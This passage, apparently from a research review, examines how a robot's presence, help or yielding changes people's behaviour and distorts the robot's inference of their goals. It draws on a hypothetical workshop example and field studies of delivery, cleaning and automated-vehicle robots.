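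The robot might then try to learn her reaction from the same record. Suppose it assumes that its presence multiplies her visits to the axe end by some unknown factor, and it has seen her go there on 40% of her moves. An axe-seeker with a factor of one half fits this record perfectly, and so does a hammer-seeker with a factor of two, who perhaps finds the robot interesting. Observing more moves will make the 40% estimate more precise but won't help the robot choose between the two explanations. Steinhardt and Evans make the general point in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning that a system can become very good at predicting what it observes without getting any better at inferring what it cannot observe. Milli and Dragan found this in practice when a model that predicted people's demonstrations more accurately did not make a robot better at working out what those people were trying to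 teach. To separate the two explanations, the workshop robot needs information that is missing from its record, such as how she moves when it is elsewhere, or a well-founded assumption that robots in front of tools put people off more often than they attract them.

Changing the decision rule can protect the worker even while the robot's belief stays wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the naive robot never assigns zero probability to the worker wanting the axe. With the worst-case reward of Alamdari and colleagues, it would therefore keep hanging up the axe, at a penalty of 1.5 each time, even for a worker who has never wanted it.

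## How people behave when a robot is near or watching

The workshop figures were hypothetical, including the most important one, that a robot at the axe end halves the worker's visits there. In field studies of real robots, people step aside, stop, stare, help or ignore them. Laboratory experiments and medical research give some idea of how much people change their behaviour because someone or something is watching. Hardly any of this research was designed to study goal inference, but it shows what kind of evidence a robot would have to use to infer people's goals.

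### Getting out of the robot's way

For *Walking with Robots* (2026), Brown, Pelikan and Broth filmed two floor-cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, among passengers at a large European airport. From six hours of video they picked 40 episodes and transcribed 22 short clips in detail. They chose the clips for what designers could learn from them and did not count anything, so the clips show what people sometimes do around a robot but not how often.

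In one clip, a couple and a mother with her child walk across a hall towards a robot. It could have cleared their path in time by carrying on, but it stops directly in front of them, so they stop too. For a few seconds nobody moves, because the passengers can't tell whether the robot is letting them through or is stuck. Then they set off around it, one pair on each side. At almost the same moment, the robot moves into the path of the mother and child, and she has to pull the child nearly at a run to get past. Brown and other co-authors had earlier used the name "halting problem" for the same behaviour in self-driving cars, which stop for no visible reason and then move off just as another driver decides to go.

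A naive robot would misread every stage of this. It could infer from the stop that the passengers had reached their destination, from the detour that they wanted something off to the side, and from the run that the mother was late for a flight. With a high $\beta$, the robot would need only a few steps to reach these conclusions.

In another clip, three people are queuing at a café when the robot heads for the gap between the first and the second. The man in front steps forward and the two women behind him step back. The robot stops, wiggles, and eventually goes round the queue. Anyone familiar with queues can see that all three people want to be served. A robot that judged only by movement would see the two women back away from the counter and lower its estimate that they want anything there, which would give it less reason to keep out of the queue next time. Outside the toilets, a couple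 grab their bags because the robot is driving between them and their luggage, but such a robot would probably infer that they are about to leave.

Cheon and Shin (2025), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, spent a week in each of two Seoul districts walking alongside knee-high delivery robots. People there also consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside for anyone. Instead, a robot would sound a car horn or play a recorded voice that politely asked people to let it through. The paper is mainly about the method of walking with robots, so its findings are partial and come without counts. If the pattern is right, a naive robot would conclude that hardly anyone minds giving up the middle of the pavement. A considerate robot with this belief would see little harm in taking the middle, and would then rarely see what people do when they have it to themselves.

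Some people can't easily move out of a robot's way. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, who felt that they would have to compete with robots for space on the pavement. The paper also describes a delivery robot that stopped on a kerb cut, the ramp between road and pavement, and blocked a wheelchair user's way. A pedestrian would have stepped around the robot and up the kerb, but the wheelchair user could only wait. A robot that expected everyone to react like the pedestrian might take her waiting as a sign that she didn't want to use the ramp.

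### Ignoring, looking and helping

Most people may not react visibly at all. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had hidden operators drive a delivery robot up to a puddle with leaves in it on a Sydney university campus and stop it there, as if it were unsure whether to go on. A pair of lenses on top flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them could read what the problem was. In 15.5 hours at three locations, passers-by stepped in 29 times, 17 of them in groups. Based on the researchers' traffic estimates, roughly 13,000 people went past, or about 450 for each intervention. The busiest path had about 930 people for each intervention, compared with just over 200 at the other two locations, even though it was the only place where the robot also beeped for attention.

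The researchers interviewed 21 people who had looked at the robot and walked on. Nine had not realised that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine had understood that it was in difficulty but did not intervene, five of them because the robot was somebody else's property. A robot that took walking on as a sign of indifference would have misread at least some people who were being polite.

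People can also ignore a robot to send it a message. Han and colleagues describe earlier trials of a robotic dustbin in which many people deliberately ignored the robot when they did not want it to come over. Ignoring it was a reaction to the robot and good evidence of what the person wanted from it, but a model that leaves out the robot cannot use this evidence.

Some people on the Sydney campus stopped and looked around after they noticed the robot. One person said they had assumed it was a test and were looking for whoever was in charge. A naive robot might conclude that this person had lost something or was waiting for a friend. The people who helped would mislead it more. They left their route, crouched beside a puddle and in a few cases cleared the leaves away, although most had come over out of curiosity. One reported being worried about "someone's delivery". None of them had been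 on their way to the puddle, but a robot that did not account for its own effect on people would rate the puddle as a likely goal.

Commercial robots get similar help. Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2024), in *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, collected 177 TikTok videos of people meeting delivery robots. They found three typical problems: the robot needs people to make way, press the button at a traffic light or push it free. They also cite field reports of passers-by who cleared snow from a robot's path and a window cleaner who paused work to let robots through. A naive robot that saw the cleaner stop could conclude that the window was finished. If it were also considerate, it would then see no harm in parking in front of the window.

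### What the field studies do not measure

To calculate the correction factor $C$ for any of these scenes, researchers would need to compare how people with each goal act with and without the robot. The airport and Seoul studies report only what people did with a robot present, and nobody recorded what those people were trying to do. Sometimes the setting makes the goal clear, as in a queue. Yu, Wang and colleagues interviewed 45 people about the robot, but not about where they had been going. Field studies therefore show that people react to robots, but the size of the resulting error in goal inference is mostly unmeasured.

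The researchers may have caused part of the reaction. At the airport, two of them walked near the robot with cameras and signs saying they were recording for research, and a member of the cleaning staff came along. Some passengers glanced at the group, so the videos show reactions to the robot and the people accompanying it.

### Being watched

Experiments can compare how people behave with and without a robot present. In *Robot Presence and Human Honesty*, Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues (2015) gave 60 people a task in which they could earn more by cheating. Participants saw a square full of dots for 1.25 seconds and had to report which half held more. In one block of trials, they earned 10 cents for a correct answer and 1 cent for a wrong one. In two other blocks, they earned 10 cents whenever they named a particular side, right or wrong, although they were still told to be accurate. Some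 participants were alone. Others shared the room with an experimenter, or with a robot head that glanced around and sometimes looked at them. Neither the experimenter nor the robot could see the participant's screen.

They measured cheating as the share of trials with errors that earned the participant money, minus the share with errors that cost money. When the pay depended on the side, this index averaged 0.286 for people alone, 0.199 with the robot and 0.201 with the experimenter. The index was about 30% lower with either observer, but the evidence for a real reduction in cheating is weak. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the three conditions (p = 0.71), and the difference in the index only just reached significance (p = 0.05) in a post hoc, one-tailed test that pooled the robot and experimenter conditions.

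If the effect is real, these people cheat less with a robot in the room than they would alone. A robot that ignored this when estimating how much they care about money compared with following instructions would overestimate how much they care about the instructions. The reaction also depends on the person's goal, because a robot can only deter people from cheating if they were inclined to cheat. This dependence is why ignoring the reaction would bias the robot's inference.

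Participants thought the robot had looked at them 46% of the time and the experimenter had looked at them 27% of the time, although both followed the same gaze programme. People respond to what they believe the robot is doing, so a reaction model that includes only where the robot's head is pointing would not account for this difference.

The result did not carry over to a public space. In *Let's Be Honest*, Forlizzi, Saensuksopa and colleagues (2016) put a tray of sweets marked "Reserved" in a student common area. They ran three sessions with the tray unattended, three with a person sitting beside it and three with a robot there instead, and counted everyone who came within two metres.

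| Who was at the table | Passers-by | Looked at the table | Took a snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 308 | 106 (34%) | 9 |
| A person | 210 | 95 (45%) | 2 |
| A robot | 303 | 219 (72%) | 15 |

People took almost no snacks when the person was there, but they still took some in front of the robot. One student got a friend to turn the robot around so that he could take a cookie, and another said, "It's a robot, we could take a cookie." However, 13 of the 15 snacks taken with the robot there went in a single session, and Forlizzi and colleagues considered the numbers too small for a significance test. The robot's effect on attention is much clearer. The odds that a passer-by would look at the table were about five times as high with the robot there as with nobody. If the robot treated looking as a sign of wanting a snack, it would count twice as many people who wanted one as it would from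 a hidden camera. Many of them were actually interested in the robot, which they talked to, waved at and photographed.

Later experiments suggest that the robot's behaviour matters more than its presence. In Sofia Petisca's doctoral research, a robot that only gazed at people inhibited cheating, but one that made small talk did not. A robot that showed it was aware of what the participant was doing also reduced cheating. People at home cheated just as much with a video of a robot looking at them as they did alone. The gaze had no effect without the robot in the room, but people may have ignored it because a recording can't see them.

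Gaze can also change how long people take to decide. In an experiment described in Neuroscience News' *When Humans Play in Competition With a Humanoid Robot*, 40 people played Chicken against the humanoid robot iCub. Two simulated cars drive towards each other, and each player chooses whether to swerve or keep going. Belkaid, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2021) found in *Mutual gaze with a robot affects human neural activity* that eye contact with the robot delayed people's decisions. A robot that took slowness as a sign of weak preferences would underestimate how strongly the people it looked at preferred one option.

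### The Hawthorne effect

Much more research has studied people who know that other people are observing or studying them. The Hawthorne effect is named after a telephone factory near Chicago, where output rose among workers whom managers supervised closely for a research programme between 1924 and 1933. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies designed to test for such an effect, all but one in the health sciences. Twelve found a statistically significant effect of some kind and five clearly found none.

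McCambridge and colleagues summarised the yes-or-no outcomes as odds ratios, which here means the odds that people do something when they are taking part in research, divided by the odds when they are not. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The pooled ratio was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). It was 1.21 (1.03 to 1.41) for the eight studies in which people were under observation or knew they were being studied. For the five randomised trials alone it was 1.06 (0.98 to 1.14), which is compatible with no effect. The studies differed so much that the researchers doubted whether there is any single Hawthorne effect.

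A newer review, *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022), pooled 15 later studies and found a ratio of 1.41 (1.13 to 1.75). The result varied with the quality of the evidence. The ratio was only 1.04 (0.99 to 1.09) in the eight studies with better evidence, and 1.79 in the seven with weaker evidence. The review's definition of the effect also includes differences between people who agree to join a study and those who decline, so even the larger ratios do not measure only the reaction to being watched. The review also cites an earlier review of hand-washing, in which estimates of the effect ranged from −6.9% to 65.3%.

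The comparable ratio in the workshop is six, because the robot, by standing at the axe end, lowered the odds that an axe-seeker would go there on any given move from 4 to 2/3. The naive robot starts to drift towards the wrong goal once this ratio exceeds four. A ratio of 1.21 would lower her probability of going to the axe end only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the robot would still reach the right answer almost as fast. If workshop staff respond to a watching robot about as much as patients and nurses respond to researchers, being watched will distort the inference far less than having a robot in the way.

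That holds only when different goals lead to clearly different behaviour. Suppose an axe-seeker goes to the axe end on 55% of her moves and a hammer-seeker on 45%, because both spend most of the day on other things. A factor of 1.21 would then bring the axe-seeker down to just over 50%, and the naive robot would learn almost nothing about her however long it watched.

### Attention, avoidance and courtesy

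When a robot catches people's attention, they look at it and sometimes walk towards it, so a naive robot will overestimate how much they want whatever is next to it. When people avoid the robot, it will underestimate how much they want the things near it. Courteous people respond to where the robot is going as well as where it is. They give up the spot it is heading for, so it underestimates how much they wanted that spot. When they come closer to help, it overestimates how much they want what is nearby.

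A robot therefore can't correct for its presence by always adjusting in one direction. The snack study doesn't settle whether robots put people off more often than they attract them. Of the people who crossed the area, 66% came within two metres of the unattended table, compared with 49% when the robot was there, but most of the difference comes from one busy unattended session. In the other two, the share was 52%.

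Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. Suppose a quarter of hammer-seekers are so curious about the robot that they make 60% of their moves to the axe end, and the rest are so wary that they make only about 7% of their moves there. As a group they go to the axe end 20% of the time, as the baseline model predicts. A robot that checked its model against the group average would find nothing wrong, but it would still become certain that each curious worker wanted the axe.

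### Getting used to robots

If reactions faded quickly, a naive robot could wait. An axe-seeker who had stopped minding the robot would again go to the axe end on 80% of her moves, and each move would on average undo the damage of three earlier ones. This would work only if the robot had not taken the axe away in the meantime.

Cheon and Shin chose their two districts because robots had been running there for more than a year, long enough for the novelty to have worn off. In the crowded central district, almost nobody stopped to look at a robot. In the quieter district on the outskirts, people still did, and some opened the lids of parked robots while they waited for their food. People gave way to the robots in both districts. Cheon and Shin did not observe the first weeks, so they could not tell whether attention had faded while courtesy lasted. It may have, but people in a hurry may never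 have paid much attention. On the Sydney campus, where no mobile robots were in service, most passers-by ignored the robot from the first day.

Experience could also strengthen a reaction. Hoffman and colleagues expect people to behave more honestly around robots if they learn that robots record and report what they do, and to start ignoring them if they find out the robots are only there for show. The Hawthorne studies provide little evidence about the long run. Only two of the 19 found effects that lasted beyond six months, and both relied on repeated assessments and on people's own reports.

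Whether bystanders get used to a robot also depends on who they are. The airport robots work every day, but many passengers meet them only once, so there are always people who haven't adjusted to them. The cleaners who work beside the robots have had time to adjust. A robot that applied the same correction to both groups would be wrong about at least one of them. In the workshop, suppose the robot has the correct model of a newcomer but keeps using it for a hammer-seeker who no longer reacts to it. Each of her moves should shift its log-odds towards the hammer by 0.83 on average, but the shift is only 0.05 because the robot still discounts every move to the hammer end as possible avoidance.

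## How people behave when a robot helps or gives way

A considerate robot brings someone a tool, hangs another back on the wall or stops to let her pass. Each of these actions changes what she does next, even if her goal stays the same.

A robot's help changes which actions are worth taking, even when the worker's goal stays the same. A worker who needs the hammer would normally cross the workshop to get it, but if the robot is about to put it on the bench, she leaves the fetching to the robot. If it brings the wrong tool, she spends time correcting it. If she can't tell what it will do, she may try something just to find out. After it has hung up the axe every evening for a month, she stops checking that the axe is there. A naive robot would treat all of this behavior as evidence about which tool she wants.

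Help can even erase the evidence that justified it. A hammer-seeker who no longer minds the robot makes 80% of her moves to the hammer end. When the naive robot is sufficiently sure that she wants the hammer, it carries the hammer to her bench, and she then makes only 30% of her moves to that end. Each move now lowers the robot's log-odds on the hammer by 0.55 on average, so it eventually stops bringing the hammer. She then has to fetch it herself, each move raises the log-odds by 0.83 on average, and the robot resumes helping. In the long run it helps her during 60% of her moves, and it stops each time because its help has reduced her trips to the hammer end. Unlike the robot that kept the axe, it doesn't get stuck, because the evidence returns when the help ends.

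### The stationarity assumption in shared control

Engineers who build assistance for robot operators have to deal with this problem directly. In shared control, a person steers a robot arm or a wheelchair while a program adjusts the commands. The program usually doesn't know what the person is trying to reach, so it infers the goal from the steering. It then blends the two:

$$a_{\text{applied}} = \gamma\, u + (1-\gamma)\, a_{\text{assist}}$$

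Here $u$ is the person's command, $a_{\text{assist}}$ is the program's best guess at a helpful one, and $\gamma$ is the person's share of the control.

Most such programs rely on the stationarity assumption. They interpret a person's steering as if she were operating the robot alone, even though the robot is already departing from her commands. This is convenient because designers can compare her commands with known ways of doing the task on the unassisted robot, and they avoid the circular problem of a program adapting to a person who is adapting to it. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested whether people steer the same way with a program's help as without it.

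In the first study, 24 people used the arrow keys to move a spiked ball around an on-screen window and pop drifting bubbles. The ball was hard to control because it could cross the window in about two thirds of a second. Everyone played three one-minute games, in varying order. Under direct control ($\gamma = 1$), the ball followed the player's commands. Under assistance ($\gamma = 0.5$), its motion was the average of the player's command and the program's. Under guided autonomy ($\gamma = 0$), the program steered the ball and used the player's key presses only to infer which bubble the player wanted.

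Players popped more bubbles with each increase in assistance. After each game they described their strategy, and two raters sorted the answers into seven themes. The table shows how many of the 24 players mentioned each theme.

| What players described | Direct control | Assistance | Guided autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the robot's lead | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
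| Doing very little | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Steering in a rough direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Aiming at groups of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Controlling the ball actively | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Using a specific tactic | 16 | 7 | 6 |

With assistance, many players aimed roughly at a group of bubbles and left the fine steering to the program. One player "stopped caring about accuracy since the system took care of it for me". With guided autonomy, some mashed the keys and others hardly touched them. Players in that condition could use the keys only to signal their goal to the program, and because they felt they had no control, they largely stopped using them to signal it.

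The program couldn't distinguish key-mashing from a real preference. Suppose there is one bubble to the left of the ball and one to the right, and a player holds down the right arrow without thinking. The study's inference rule scores a command by how well its direction matches the direction of each bubble. If $\beta$ is 1, every reading of the held key multiplies the odds on the right-hand bubble by $e^2$, or about 7.4. After five readings the odds are about 22,000 to 1. The mistake didn't affect the score in this game, because every bubble was worth ten points. The study measured how the input changed, but not how often the program picked the bubble the player had in mind.

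The recorded key presses fit the players' accounts. With guided autonomy, people pressed keys for a smaller share of the time than in either other condition, and the total amount by which they changed direction differed between all three conditions. These differences do not by themselves refute the stationarity assumption, which concerns the rule people follow for choosing what to press in a given situation. A player who always steers towards the nearest bubble will change direction less often if a program is already sending the ball straight at it. The players' descriptions of random key-pressing are better evidence against the assumption, since no rule for aiming at bubbles would produce it.

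In the second study, Aronson and Short set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to use it to pick up one of two cups of sweets. This time the "assistance" hindered people, because the program assumed that their goal was one of three arbitrary points around the edge of the workspace. The cups were somewhere in the middle, so the program kept pulling the arm away from where people wanted it. The 30 participants each made eight attempts, in two sets of four. In the first set, they grasped a cup in 42 of 120 attempts (35%).

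The difficulty of the second set depended on how people had done in the first. The 16 who had succeeded at most once got a slower arm and a weaker pull, and grasped a cup in 61 of 64 attempts. The nine who had succeeded twice kept the original setting and succeeded in 16 of 36. The five who had done best got a faster arm and a stronger pull, and succeeded in 10 of 20.

Aronson and Short argue that people who steered as if they had direct control could not have succeeded, so those who did succeed must have adapted. That is plausible, but they had no group that used the arm without the false assistance, so the 35% doesn't show how much the pull hindered people or how much of it they learned to overcome. Someone who pushes towards the cup whenever the arm drifts away will correct for some of the pull without adopting a new strategy.

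Several participants said they looked for a position above a cup where their push and the program's pull balanced, and let the arm hover there before lowering it. The designers had not planned for these stable points. One participant said they first moved the arm around to see how it responded. A program that treats every movement as a step towards a goal would count such tests as evidence that the person wanted whatever the arm was pointing at. Participants also improved slightly with practice, averaging 0.3 more successes in the four later attempts of the two sets than in the four earlier ones (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.56).

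Both tasks were simple so that people could learn them in minutes. Of the 54 participants in the two studies, 47 were students, and many in the second study had watched others use the arm before their turn. All the participants were users of the robot, not bystanders. A bystander has less reason to study how the robot works and may never try to steer it. But she can see that the hammer is already on the bench without studying the robot, so leaving work to the helper is the reaction most likely to carry over to her.

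### Help in a web browser

People may also change how they work over a longer period. Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026), in *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance*, gave 18 people from a university, aged 21 to 32, a browser extension that suggests what to do next in a web search. For the first week, it only recorded what they did. For the next two weeks, it also made suggestions. People accepted 36.4% of them on average.

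The average query grew from 3.5 to 4.1 terms, and the average session shrank from 6.8 to 5.2 queries. Both changes were statistically significant, and Zerhoudi and Granitzer interpret them as a gain in efficiency due to the assistant. That may be right, but the unassisted week always came first, so the changes could also come from shifts in students' coursework or from people getting used to an extension that records them. There was no control group that used the extension for three weeks without suggestions, which would have shown how much changed with time alone. It is also unclear whether people took the extra terms from suggestions. If they did, the longer queries partly record what the assistant wrote.

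The extension starts with a preset profile of the user, such as "exploratory" or "lookup", and then adapts it. If the assistant did cause the change, a program that ignored its own influence could wrongly conclude from the shorter sessions that a user had stopped exploring and now wanted quick facts, when she was researching the same subject with better queries.

The extension's training makes this kind of mistake more likely. The extension predicts the user's next action, such as a narrower query, and uses a small language model to write a suggestion that steers her toward it. If she accepts, the extension raises the probability it gives to that action. After training, it predicted people's next actions correctly 38.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the better of two generic profiles. Zerhoudi and Granitzer see this as proof that the extension had learned individual habits. But they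 tested it on the last fifth of each person's data from the weeks with suggestions, and some of those actions may have been easier to predict because the extension had just suggested them.

### Cars that always stop

Bystanders are more likely to meet a machine that gives way than one that fetches things for them, and automated cars are the most studied example. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) uses game theory to argue that pedestrians will take advantage of cars that avoid every risk. His summary for planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), explains the argument using the game of Chicken, in which the driver who swerves first loses. Pedestrians now usually let cars go first, even when they have the right of way, because a collision would hurt them far more and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. They know an automated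 car has no such driver, so they can step out whenever it has room to brake, and in dense city centres the cars may hardly move.

The argument doesn't require anyone to want anything new. Say that a pedestrian gains $v$ seconds by going first, loses the equivalent of $L$ seconds if the car hits her, and thinks it will fail to stop with probability $q$. She steps out if

$$v > qL$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose that $L$ is a million seconds. If one human driver in 10,000 fails to stop, the pedestrian's expected loss from stepping out is 100 seconds, so she won't do it to save ten. If one automated car in ten million fails to stop, her expected loss is a tenth of a second, so she steps out. Only $q$ has changed, but a car that had learned about pedestrians from how they treat human drivers would infer that going first was worth more than 100 seconds to her. If the car were considerate,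 it would then give way even more readily to people who seemed to be in such a hurry, and more of them would step out.

For this to happen, people have to know which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that while automated and human-driven cars share the road and look alike, people may wait to be sure that a car has seen them. Recognising an automated car may not embolden them, though. *Subjective risk and associated electrodermal activity of a self-driving car passenger* cites earlier research in which people were less likely to cross in front of an automated vehicle when they recognised it as one.

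Recent evidence from traffic is mixed. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), passengers complained that the cars were too timid, and one said that other drivers dared to cut in front of them for that reason. But the passenger could not know how those drivers treat everyone else. *Wait or cross* (2026) summarises a study of 319 jaywalkers filmed in Nanjing, who were more likely to rush across when a vehicle gave way by slowing, stopping or swerving. That finding is about traffic in general and doesn't show that people treat automated cars worse.

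Other results point the opposite way. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) reports that pedestrians yielded more often to automated vehicles than to human-driven ones, perhaps because they were unsure what the automated ones would do. The study covers dangerous encounters and mainly aims to model pedestrians, so it provides little evidence about how often people step out in ordinary traffic. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) reports 23 cases in which a pedestrian hesitated in front of a left-turning vehicle. Nine of those vehicles were automated, which the researchers considered a lot because their data included few automated vehicles. They suggest that the automated cars' smooth driving may have contributed, since a car that doesn't visibly slow down gives no sign that it will yield. However, these counts can't be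 converted into rates without the number of encounters with each kind of vehicle.

Pedestrians who expect automated vehicles to stop may not behave differently around them. According to the review in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025), one research group found that pedestrians expected fully automated vehicles always to stop for them, but saw no discernible difference in how people behaved around the two kinds of vehicle in real traffic. Another study in the review linked the expectation to riskier behaviour. The evidence so far doesn't support the claim that pedestrians generally exploit cautious cars, but it doesn't rule it out, because the claim is about streets where such cars are common and people have learned to trust them.

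### What people do when they know they are safe

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tests a remedy for cars that yield so much that they get nowhere. As a small vehicle and a pedestrian approached the same point, the vehicle became more likely to slow down, but there was always some chance that it would keep going. In principle, that chance gives people a reason to let it pass. This is an awkward solution for a considerate agent, because it works by deliberately leaving the other person with some risk or discomfort.

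Twenty-seven people each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to take small steps from tile to tile to keep them slow too. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments, but the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close, so this figure doesn't show that pedestrians had an advantage.

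The vehicle's passenger had to make an emergency stop three times in the 540 crossings. The pedestrians involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Although there were only three, these stops are the clearest example in this research of people acting aggressively towards a machine because they know it will stop.

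Soni and Fox also estimated how much people wanted to avoid a collision by finding the penalty that best explained their choices. The penalty was three seconds, whereas in real traffic they would have expected something like millions of seconds. The vehicle was too slow to do much harm, a person on board could stop it, and the estimate may partly reflect the discomfort of a near miss. The estimate therefore describes how people treat a nearly harmless, supervised vehicle. A robot that relied on it on a real road would badly underestimate how much people value their safety.

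### When the car stops giving way

The assumption that automated cars always yield is out of date, if it was ever true. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in one week. By the end of 2025, the once deferential cars had become impatient with pedestrians and were bending traffic laws, according to *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). Habits people learned from the older, politer cars could now put them in danger, and the evidence a car gathered about people in those years would be outdated.

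Fowler's experience is also a case of goal inference. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross, which Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks* describes as judging whether people seem about to cross or are just milling around. Fowler would step onto the crosswalk, look at the car and wait to see whether it would stop. If the software took that pause as a sign that he did not mean to cross, it mistook his reaction to the car for his goal, and by driving on, the car gave him a reason to wait even longer next time. It is uncertain whether this happened, since the software may allow for people who hesitate, and Waymo also said that a car might not stop if the cars beside it didn't.

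### Goals, means and attitudes to the robot

Fowler already wanted to cross, and the car affected only how he did it. But help can also change what people want, and some people change their behaviour because of how they feel about the robot. Suppose the workshop robot starts bringing the hammer to the bench every morning, and the worker spends more time hammering. She may have put off the job that needs the axe because the hammering job is now so easy to do first. She may have the same job as before but hammer whenever she has a spare minute, since she no longer has to fetch the tool. Or she may be using the hammer out of politeness, or to see whether the robot will bring it again.

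These explanations make different predictions about what she would do if the help stopped, or if a conveyor belt delivered the hammer instead.

| Why she hammers more | If nobody brings the hammer | If a conveyor belt brings it |
|---|---|---|
| She has taken on a different job | Fetches it herself until the job is done | Carries on |
| The same job is easier this way | Goes back to her old routine | Carries on |
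| She is being polite to the robot or playing with it | Stops | Stops |

While the robot keeps bringing the hammer, all three look the same. They can also overlap in real cases, since a person can be polite and save herself a walk at the same time.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to the conveyor-belt comparison, because it kept the payoffs the same and changed only the partner. In one of its games, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. Second players knew their partner had trusted them, so their choice did not depend on what they expected the partner to do.

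In the United States, 75% of second players shared with a human partner, but only 34% shared with an AI. In Japan, the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who took everything from an AI reported an average guilt of 0.7, compared with 2.5 in Japan. An AI that watched the American players and didn't account for its own effect on them would conclude that two thirds don't share, although three quarters do when their partner is human.

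These were one-off online games for small sums, in which nobody could get hurt, so the percentages don't apply to streets or workshops. The games do show that a wish to take advantage of a machine can be a separate motive, and that its strength can differ between countries. People's motives also vary around real robots. Brown and colleagues mention early observations of children who found they could interfere with a robot's movements by playing with its sensors. *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* cites a study in which people preferred that they and the robot each give way a little. If someone with that preference steps aside for a robot that has already stopped for her, she may still want to get past as much as someone who walks straight at it.

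## Building people's reactions into the inference

The most direct remedy is to give the robot a reaction model. A robot seldom knows in advance how a particular person reacts to it, so it has to estimate that along with her goal. Let $\rho$ stand for her reactivity, a number for how strongly the robot's presence changes what she does. The robot keeps a probability for every combination of goal and reactivity and updates them together:

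$$P(g,\rho \mid a,x) \;\propto\; P(a \mid g,\rho,x)\,P(g,\rho)$$

To get its belief that she wants the axe, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that include the axe.

In the workshop, suppose that when the robot stands at one end of the room, it multiplies the worker's visits to that end by $\rho$. The robot considers three values: 1 (she ignores it), 1/2 and 1/4. When it stands at the axe end, the model gives these probabilities that she goes there:

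| Her goal | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 1/2$ | $\rho = 1/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axe | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Hammer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

In the earlier case, an axe-seeker makes four of her first ten moves to the axe end. The naive robot put the probability that she wanted the axe at 0.06, and a robot that knew she halves her visits put it at 0.96. A robot that starts with equal probabilities for all six combinations ends up at 0.77. It is less confident than the robot that knew her reaction, but it still favours the right goal.

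Simulations suggest that this kind of joint inference can work with much richer models, if their form is right. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulated people who search a maze with a decaying memory and act sensibly on what they still remember. An observer estimated how fast each person forgets while also tracking what that person currently believed. It kept many guesses about both and gave more weight to those that predicted the person's next action well. It recovered the true rate of forgetting in fewer than 100 steps. But the observer was given the task and the mathematical form of the forgetting, and only had to find one number, whereas nobody has a similarly reliable formula for how people react to robots.

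### A model of people who adapt

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) proposed a reaction model and tested it on people. In its example, a person and a robot carry a table through a door. They can turn it so that the robot faces the door, which gives the robot's sensor a clear view, or so that the robot faces away. The person doesn't know about the sensor and may prefer the robot to face away. The table moves only when both turn it the same way.

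Their Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model treats each way of doing the task as a mode, a fixed rule for what both partners do at every point. The person starts in her own mode and sees which mode the robot is following. At the next step, she switches to the robot's mode with probability $\eta$, her adaptability, and otherwise keeps her own. (The paper writes $\alpha$ for $\eta$.) She remembers only the last $k$ steps, so each partner's mode is the one that partner followed most often in those steps. The model also allows a small chance of a random action, which leaves the estimate of her adaptability unchanged.

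The robot considers five values of $\eta$: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose it starts by giving them equal probability. Each time the person sees that she and the robot disagree and still turns the table her own way, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by $1-\eta$ and rescales. Its average estimate of $\eta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after one refusal and to 0.17 after two.

The robot then has to choose what to do without knowing $\eta$. Nikolaidis and colleagues use a planning method for problems in which some variables are visible (here, the table's angle and the recent modes) and others are hidden (here, $\eta$). The plan accounts for what the robot will learn from the person's response, so an action can be worth taking even if it doesn't move the table. The robot begins by turning the table its own way and gives in once it is confident that the person won't adapt. With a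 simulated person who never adapts, it gave in after two steps.

### Trying the model on people

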